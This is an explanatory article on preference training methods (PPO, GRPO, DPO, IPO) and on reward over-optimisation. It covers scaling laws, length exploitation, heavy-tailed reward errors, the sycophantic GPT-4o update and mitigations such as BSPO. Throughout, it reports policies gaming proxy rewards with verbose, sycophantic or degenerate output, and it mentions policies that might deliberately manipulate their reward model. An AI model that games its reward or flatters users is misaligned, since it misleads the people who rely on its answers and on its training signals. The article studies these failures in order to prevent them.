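# Reward over-optimisation and length exploitation in preference training, with online and offline methods compared

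## How online reinforcement learning and offline direct methods train on preferences

Preference training adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that people like its answers better. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and usually also instruction tuning, in which it learns from worked examples to answer a request instead of continuing it. The training data are comparisons between answers, because a person who would struggle to write an ideal summary, or to grade one out of ten, can usually say which of two summaries is better.

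The first widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe from that period as instruction tuning on about 10,000 examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Current models go through more stages, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference training still shapes what programs can't check, mostly style and the small qualities of an answer that people notice but find hard to specify.

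RLHF trains a separate network on preference comparisons to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. Newer algorithms, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, skip the scoring network and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Both approaches start from the same model of human choice and the same objective.

### From comparisons to a score

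Let $x$ be a prompt, such as a request to summarise a forum post, and $y$ a response. The language model is a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with the preferred one labelled $y_w$ and the other $y_l$.

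To turn such labels into a score, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two rewards fixes the odds of the choice:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three has a 95% chance. The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding 100 points to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change them. The derivation of DPO relies on this property. The model also assumes that a single scale can rank all responses, which is false if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

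A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually take the instruction-tuned model, add a layer that outputs one number, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where the average runs over the preference pairs. This is ordinary two-way classification. The loss falls as the network gives winners higher scores than losers. What comes out is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. It inherits whatever quirks the raters had, and its fit rests only on the kinds of responses that the raters saw.

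### Raising the score without drifting too far

The next step is to make the policy produce high-scoring responses while holding it near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

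The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. At 3 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about 20 times as probable under that policy as under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this movement, so a low $\beta$ allows a larger divergence. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

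Developers use reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete tokens, and they cannot directly differentiate the reward through the sampling of those tokens. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty at each token for departing from the reference policy. Another network, typically about as large as the policy, predicts the reward. PPO raises the probability of tokens where the result exceeds the prediction and lowers it where the result falls short, and it limits how much each update can change the policy.

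*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use the second network. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in that work. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A response one standard deviation above the mean receives an advantage of 1, and in the basic version every token in it receives that same advantage. GRPO also adds the KL penalty to the loss rather than to the reward.

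Best-of-$n$ is a cruder way to use a reward model. It draws $n$ responses, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This leaves the policy unchanged but takes more compute at inference, because every query requires $n$ responses.

### Deriving DPO

The objective above has an exact solution, and DPO comes from writing that solution backwards. Fix a prompt and put both terms under one average, so that the task is to maximise the expected value of $r(x,y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation:

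$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum over all responses $Z(x)$, and divide by it to get a proper distribution $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

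$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring 0.1 higher than another response raises a response's probability relative to the other by a factor of 2.7, and scoring 1 higher raises it by a factor of about 22,000. Small errors in the reward can therefore change the policy substantially when $\beta$ is low.

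The formula is hard to use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $h_\pi(x,y) = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the log-ratio between a policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's.

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels in the difference. What remains contains no separate reward. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and applying the same classification loss as before, yields the DPO loss:

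$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, h_\pi(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The quantity $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward, which serves the same purpose as the reward model's output. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any Bradley-Terry reward can take this form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability. Lambert notes that DPO still learns a reward model, encoded in the policy's own probabilities, and that people often misunderstand this.

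As a toy example of one update, suppose a policy can give only three responses to a prompt: the chosen one, the rejected one, and a third that no rater has seen. The policy has one adjustable number (a logit) per response, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in the DPO paper. The policy starts equal to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance that the chosen response wins is 50%. The gradient weights each pair by how wrong the implicit reward is, here $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. With an exaggerated learning rate of 10, the update adds $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ to the chosen response's logit and subtracts 0.5 from the rejected one's.

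| | Reference policy | After one update | A different policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of chosen response | 0.200 | 0.326 | 0.100 |
| Probability of rejected response | 0.300 | 0.180 | 0.050 |
| Probability of unseen response | 0.500 | 0.494 | 0.850 |
| Implicit reward of chosen minus rejected | 0 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

After the update, the implicit reward orders the pair correctly, so the weight on the next step would be slightly smaller, at 0.475. The policy in the last column has halved the probability of the preferred response and moved most of its probability to a response that nobody has judged. Its loss is still lower, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two labelled responses. A gradient step would not produce this policy in the toy case. In a real network, however, all responses share the same parameters, and Lambert notes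 that DPO often lowers the probabilities of both labelled responses, the rejected one more steeply.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family

Call the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss the margin, $m$. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, point out that any suitable convex function $g$ of the margin gives a workable training loss, $\mathbb{E}[g(m)]$, and that three published methods differ only in this choice:

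- DPO uses the logistic loss, $g(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$.
- IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the squared loss, $g(m) = (m-1)^2$.
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss, $g(m) = \max(0,\,1-m)$, here without the supervised term of its original version.

They part company once a pair is already well separated. At $m = 2$ the logistic loss still slopes downwards, by about 0.12, so DPO goes on widening the gap, more and more slowly but without end. The hinge loss is flat there and SLiC leaves the pair alone. IPO has overshot its target of 1 and pulls the margin back. If every rater always prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the DPO loss has no finite minimum for that pair whatever the value of $\beta$. This was a large part of the motivation for IPO, as Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*: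 without a separately fitted reward model, DPO loses a source of restraint and may drift towards a policy that always gives the same answer. (They write IPO's target as $1/(2\tau)$ for the unscaled log-ratio difference, which is the same loss up to a constant factor with $\beta = 2\tau$.)

Tang and colleagues also generalise the equivalence argument. For each $g$, the policy that globally minimises the direct loss is the one that solves the KL-regularised objective for a reward model trained with that $g$. This equivalence holds at the global optimum, and actual runs stop well short of it.

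### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

Comparisons of DPO and PPO tend to change two things at once. The first is the reward, which is explicit in PPO, as a separate network, and implicit in DPO. The second is the data. PPO learns from responses the current policy has just written, whereas DPO in its original form learns from a fixed dataset. These two choices can be made independently, since the DPO loss works just as well on new pairs as on old ones.

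*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a form of online DPO in which the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, another language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on that pair. Calandriello and colleagues define online IPO in the same way, except that a trained preference model labels the pairs.

| Method | Reward | Responses | Source of scores or labels |
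|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | explicit | fresh, from the current policy | reward model |
| GRPO | explicit | fresh, in groups from the current policy | reward model |
| Best-of-n | explicit | fresh, from a policy that never changes | reward model |
| Online DPO | implicit | fresh pairs from the current policy | a language model as annotator |
| Online IPO | implicit | fresh pairs from the current policy | trained preference model |
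| Offline DPO | implicit | fixed pairs | labels collected beforehand |

The last column matters because online direct methods still rely on learned judges. Their loss contains no reward model, but millions of new pairs need labels, which in practice usually come from a model with its own biases.

Some methods fall between generating fresh responses and using a fixed dataset. Many systems work in rounds, generating and labelling a batch, training on it, then generating the next, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls such methods only partially online. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the dataset is fixed from which model wrote the responses. Learning is on-policy when the responses come from the model in training, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. A fixed dataset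 drawn from the reference policy is on-policy for the first update and slightly less so after each one. Other fixed datasets are off-policy from the start, as with those used for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025. Their developers took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, so neither response in a pair came from the model they were training.

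Fixed data also changes what $\beta$ does. Tang and colleagues show that when the policy is still close to the reference, a direct loss with a smooth $g$ splits into a term that favours the chosen responses and a penalty on the squared difference of log-ratios. The KL penalty has a gradient of the same form, but it applies to responses the policy currently writes, while the offline penalty applies only to responses in the dataset. The same $\beta$ can therefore constrain an online policy on whatever it writes, but leave an offline policy unconstrained on responses the dataset does not cover.

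### Goodhart's law

All of these methods optimise a proxy reward, which stands in for true quality. They are therefore subject to Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". To observe this effect, experimenters need a second measure that they treat as true quality. This gold reward is often a much larger reward model used in place of people. Over-optimisation is the regime in which further optimisation of the proxy stops improving true quality or lowers it. Typically, quality first rises with the proxy and later falls.

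Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues list two standard explanations for reward over-optimisation. The first is that online training keeps using the reward model to score new responses, some of which are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model was fitted on. Where it mistakenly gives these responses high scores, the policy will shift towards producing them. The second, which can apply even to familiar responses, is that the reward model may have learned to reward a feature that merely accompanies quality in the data.

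Length is the best-documented feature of this kind. Raters, reward models and automated judges can all show verbosity bias, a tendency to favour the longer of two equally good responses. A policy trained on their judgements can gain reward by writing longer responses that are no better, which is called length exploitation. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) treat length exploitation as a case of the Goodhart effect.

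Offline DPO can still have these problems, although the first explanation seems not to apply to it, since it has no separate reward network to exploit and never scores new responses during training. Its implicit reward comes from the same comparisons, with whatever biases they contain. The trained policy will also write responses that no rater compared, and a fixed dataset cannot correct it when it does. The DPO paper left open how over-optimisation would appear without an explicit reward model, and later work found quality deteriorating in direct methods too. It is therefore unclear whether removing the reward model reduces the problem or only moves it into the policy's own probabilities, where it is harder to see.

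## How true quality rises and then falls as a reward model is optimised

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported early evidence of over-optimisation in language models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They fitted a reward model to human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then trained a series of policies against it with PPO, using different KL penalties to vary how far each policy moved from the starting model. Hired labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' own authors. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' preference for the policies' summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and under the strongest optimisation the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

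The most heavily optimised policy was 250 nats from its starting point. Its summary of a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a forgotten password followed nearly the same template, including the misspellings, but still conveyed roughly what each post was about. The reward model's training data contained nothing like these summaries, since the most optimised examples in it came from policies within about 3 nats of their starting models.

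Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns high proxy reward on new prompts too. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, calls it a problem of measurement, not of generalisation. It can also happen when the proxy is not a neural network. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised ROUGE, an old metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with their reward models.

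### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Tracing the whole curve takes far more judgements than it is practical to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold reward, treating its scores as the measure of true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO and best-of-$n$, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. On their scale, the starting policy's mean score is zero and the gold scores have a standard deviation of one.

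The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows the effect on a single prompt in the best-of-$n$ runs. With ten draws, the small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. With 100 draws, its top answer was a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, its top answer was a pothole, whose gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Results for individual prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The pothole's score also illustrates that the gold reward comes from a model that makes errors too.

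### The two laws and where they peak

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The square root makes sense as a distance because, for small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change. Two simple formulas fitted the averaged results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast true quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient in the training objective.

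The gold reward for best-of-$n$ peaks where its derivative, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. This happens at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The curve is a parabola in $d$, so the gain falls back to zero at $d = 2d^*$, where the KL is four times its value at the peak.

For reinforcement learning the derivative is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which is zero at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

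With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, chosen only for illustration, the gold reward peaks at $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL of about 20 nats, where it is about 1.8. It then declines more slowly than for best-of-$n$, returning to its starting value only at $d = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$, or 148 nats.

Best-of-$n$ has a KL that needs no measurement. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward, and let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given one. If there are no ties, taking the best of $n$ multiplies that response's probability density by $nu^{n-1}$. The average of $\log u$ over the selected responses is $-1/n$, so

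$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-8 sampling is 1.2 nats from the starting policy, and best-of-512 is only 5.2 nats away. The table compares the RL example with a best-of-$n$ curve that uses $\alpha = 1.4$ and $\beta = 0.28$, which are also invented values.

| KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward, RL | Gold reward, best-of-n | Draws needed for best-of-n |
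|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 | 1.68 | 147 |
| 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 | 1.63 | 60,000 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 | 0.66 | 1.3 billion |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 | – | out of reach |

Best-of-$n$ can over-optimise, but the compute it requires usually keeps people from going far past the peak in true quality. PPO has no such limit, because each further training step takes about as much compute as the last.

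Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ law after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The RL law can't be right very near $d = 0$, because its slope is infinite there. Gao and colleagues also could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later fitted the RL law to direct methods, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar decline in DPO at higher KL budgets.

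### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. For best-of-$n$, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For RL, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across all sizes and let only $\beta$ fall as the proxy grew. This fit implies that a bigger reward model hardly changes the early part of an RL run but delays the fall in true quality. The delay can be large because the peak's position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. In the example above, cutting $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises it from 1.8 to 2.2. A small error in a fitted $\beta$ can therefore put the predicted peak far from the real one.

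More preference data helped too. Reward models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, then improved as data was added, the larger ones generally faster. Four passes over the same data gave no better gold reward than one, whereas four times as much data did substantially better. The coefficients didn't follow a simple formula as the amount of data changed, though later work has partly filled this gap.

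Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, as expected. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same. The larger policy therefore did not find the reward model's weaknesses sooner, although one might expect a more capable policy to do so. The comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards, and Gao and colleagues warn that policies capable of deliberately manipulating their reward model could break these trends.

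### Why the KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their PPO runs, then varied it in a separate experiment. Every run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on that curve, at a point it could also have reached by training without a penalty and stopping sooner.

The penalty depends only on distance from the reference, not on whether the reward model is scoring responses correctly, so it can limit how far the policy moves but does not steer it towards better responses. In these experiments, the penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but the gold reward was no higher. A developer who knows where true quality peaks can use the penalty to stop there, but finding that point requires some measure of true quality besides the proxy. Gao and colleagues caution that the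 result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and PPO's own limit on each update applied throughout.

KL is also a poor way to compare algorithms. At equal KL, best-of-$n$ had both optimised and over-optimised more than PPO. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a sign of this earlier. Labellers judged best-of-$n$ and PPO summaries about equally good at the same average proxy reward, although the PPO policy was further from the starting model.

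Training can increase a policy's KL from the initial model without changing the quality of its answers. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two equivalent phrasings at ten places in each answer, and training makes it always choose the first. Its KL is then $10\log 2 = 6.9$ nats, the same as from taking the best of about 2,800 draws, but its answers are no better or worse. A small, well-aimed change can instead alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. The same objection applies to any graph that puts PPO and DPO on one KL axis.

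PPO and best-of-$n$ looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. PPO began with a larger gap between the two scores but eventually reached a higher gold reward. This comparison needs a common proxy, and DPO does not have a separate proxy.

### Noise, unfamiliar responses and misspecified rewards

Why should true quality fall, instead of merely levelling off? Selection on noise is the simplest suspect. Write the proxy reward as $\hat{X} = X + Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ is independent error, both with mean zero. Choosing responses with high $\hat{X}$ favours good responses and lucky errors alike. If both parts are normally distributed,

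$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X}] = \hat{X}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, a response with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, and one with a proxy reward of 6 has an expected gold reward of 3. Under these assumptions, the expected gold reward always rises with the proxy reward, so this kind of noise can explain why the gold reward is lower than the proxy reward, but not why it eventually falls.

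Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to out-of-distribution responses. A feature may correlate with quality throughout the reward model's training data but not outside it. Their example is length, where longer answers are better up to a point, but the training data contain no answers long enough to reach it.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested this idea more directly. They collected responses from throughout RLHF training and called a response unsupported if it contained any token that a model of the reward model's training text ruled out at that position. They paired each response with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. On pairs with supported responses, the proxy agreed with the gold model 75.91% of the time, about as often as on its ordinary test set. On pairs with unsupported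 responses, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on. Some of the drop in agreement may reflect selection as well as unfamiliarity, since responses from late in training had already been optimised for high proxy scores, but its size still makes the out-of-distribution account hard to dismiss.

A misspecified reward can cause errors on familiar responses too, for example by scoring longer answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. The gold model's labels may also differ from what people want, and a synthetic experiment leaves out this source of error.

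An update to GPT-4o probably involved that last kind of error. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it three days later because the model had begun to validate almost anything users told it. According to Lambert's account of the company's post-mortem, training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the other signals. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new model. Some expert testers had said that it felt off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy.

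### When the reward error has heavy tails

The argument that noise alone can't lower true quality depends on the shape of the noise. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined heavy-tailed reward errors, where the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. They proved that when the starting policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the starting policy.

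If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit them while staying close to the original policy by producing enormous errors very rarely. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the original policy, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, a light tail, each of these policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats. A KL penalty therefore strongly discourages this exploitation when errors are light-tailed but has little effect when they are heavy-tailed.

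A related result applies when responses are selected for scoring above a proxy threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true quality of the selected responses eventually returns to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises. This happens because nearly every response that exceeds a very high threshold has a huge error, and such errors are as common among poor responses as among good ones. Independent error can therefore undo all the gains from optimisation, although in the limit it doesn't take average quality below the baseline.

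Real reward models may not behave like this. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats from the starting policy but raised its average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the theorem shows that bad policies exist but not that PPO would find them.

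The finding does not explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, because the same paper proves that relaxing the penalty should keep raising it when error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that error and quality are not independent, so that the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad ones. This can happen even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. If it is large only for mediocre responses, the highest scores will mostly go to mediocre responses that were overrated by chance. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

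### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues had found that data helped without finding the rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose one. In their simplified model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset contains $M$ comparisons, any given response suits a given prompt with probability $p$, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Then the gain in true reward, $\Delta$, obeys

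$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound has two parts. The first comes from the limit on KL divergence. Shifting a normal distribution upwards by $\Delta$ gives a divergence of $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so a limit of $K$ nats allows a shift of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is the source of the square root in Gao and colleagues' laws. The second part comes from the limited information in the data. $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ responses, of which on average $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. At best the policy picks the truly best of the suitable responses, and the highest of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound, including when the labels are noisy.

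A dataset ten times larger can support about 2.3 more nats of KL, because the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. The table gives the KL that the dataset can support and the largest possible gain, in units of $\sigma$, for two values of $p$.

| Comparisons | Useful KL, $p = 1$ | Largest gain, $p = 1$ | Useful KL, $p = 0.01$ | Largest gain, $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 | 3.0 | 2.47 |
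| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 | 5.3 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.94 | 7.6 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.39 | 9.9 | 4.45 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to a million raises the ceiling by 9% if every response is relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), and by 14% if one in a hundred is ($p = 0.01$). Here $p$ loosely represents how informative a comparison on one prompt is about other prompts. Nobody knows the right value for a real dataset.

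To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 draws on each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for one in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons brings 41% of the total improvement over the range, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 brings 33%.

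The slow growth is well supported, but the exact formula is less so, because plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the same test and did slightly better when the researchers added noise to the smallest proxy's labels. With the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicted significantly better. The pattern also held when the researchers instead reweighted sampled responses to imitate the ideal KL-regularised policy. It held even though the theory assumes normally distributed gold rewards and the ones they examined weren't quite normal.

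They trained no policies and used no human labels, so they did not test their advice to let the KL budget grow in step with $\log(pM)$ in an actual training run. PPO uses KL less efficiently than best-of-$n$ or ideal reweighting, because much of its KL comes from changes that do not increase reward. The KL values in the table, given in nats, are therefore not suitable as settings for a PPO run.

### Fresh labels, ensembles and behaviour-supported regularisation

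If the trouble comes from responses that the reward model never saw, one remedy is to label some of them and train it again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this. Split a journey of length $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and assume that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. The final gold reward is then

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

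In the earlier example, using two stages instead of one would raise the reward at 20 nats from 1.8 to 3.0. A gain that large from a single relabelling is suspicious. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and they expect it to fail once the stages become too short. Stiennon and colleagues followed the general approach, adding several thousand comparisons of summaries from policies as far as 19 nats from the starting policy to the data for their final reward model. The gain from adding stages comes from new labels, so PPO with a fixed reward model does not get it, even though it constantly generates new responses.

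Ensembles are meant to detect unfamiliar responses without new labels. A developer trains several reward models and optimises either their lowest score or their average score minus a penalty for differences between the scores, hoping that the scores will differ where data are scarce. This takes more computation, and it fails where all the models make the same mistake. Dai and colleagues included both versions among their baselines, with four reward models in each. Optimising against the ensembles still led to over-optimisation, which Dai and colleagues attributed to errors the models share on out-of-distribution responses.

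Dai and colleagues' own method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), tries to identify the region covered by the reward model's training data. They keep the language model's next-token output in the reward model and train it together with the score, so the same network scores a response and estimates how likely each of its tokens would be in the training data. During PPO, a token that the data don't support receives the lowest possible value, regardless of the finished response's reward score. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values as long as the policy stays within the supported region. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every departure from the starting policy, including moves towards responses that the reward model can score accurately.

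The BSPO experiments started from Alpaca-7B and used a gold reward model of 8 billion parameters with proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion. Under BSPO, gold reward kept rising with all three proxies and ended higher than under plain PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on the proxy reward or either ensemble. The number of unsupported tokens stayed low with BSPO but rose sharply in the runs that over-optimised. BSPO also kept improving at KL distances where gold reward had already started to fall in the penalised runs. So a policy can reach a large KL distance without harm if it stays among responses that the reward model can score reliably.

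Dai and colleagues also prove that BSPO converges to the best supported policy, as measured by the proxy. BSPO keeps a policy away from responses that the reward model has no basis for scoring, but it does not protect against a preference that the reward model learned from its data and applies to ordinary responses, such as a preference for longer ones.

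## Length bias in preference data and reward models, and attempts to remove it

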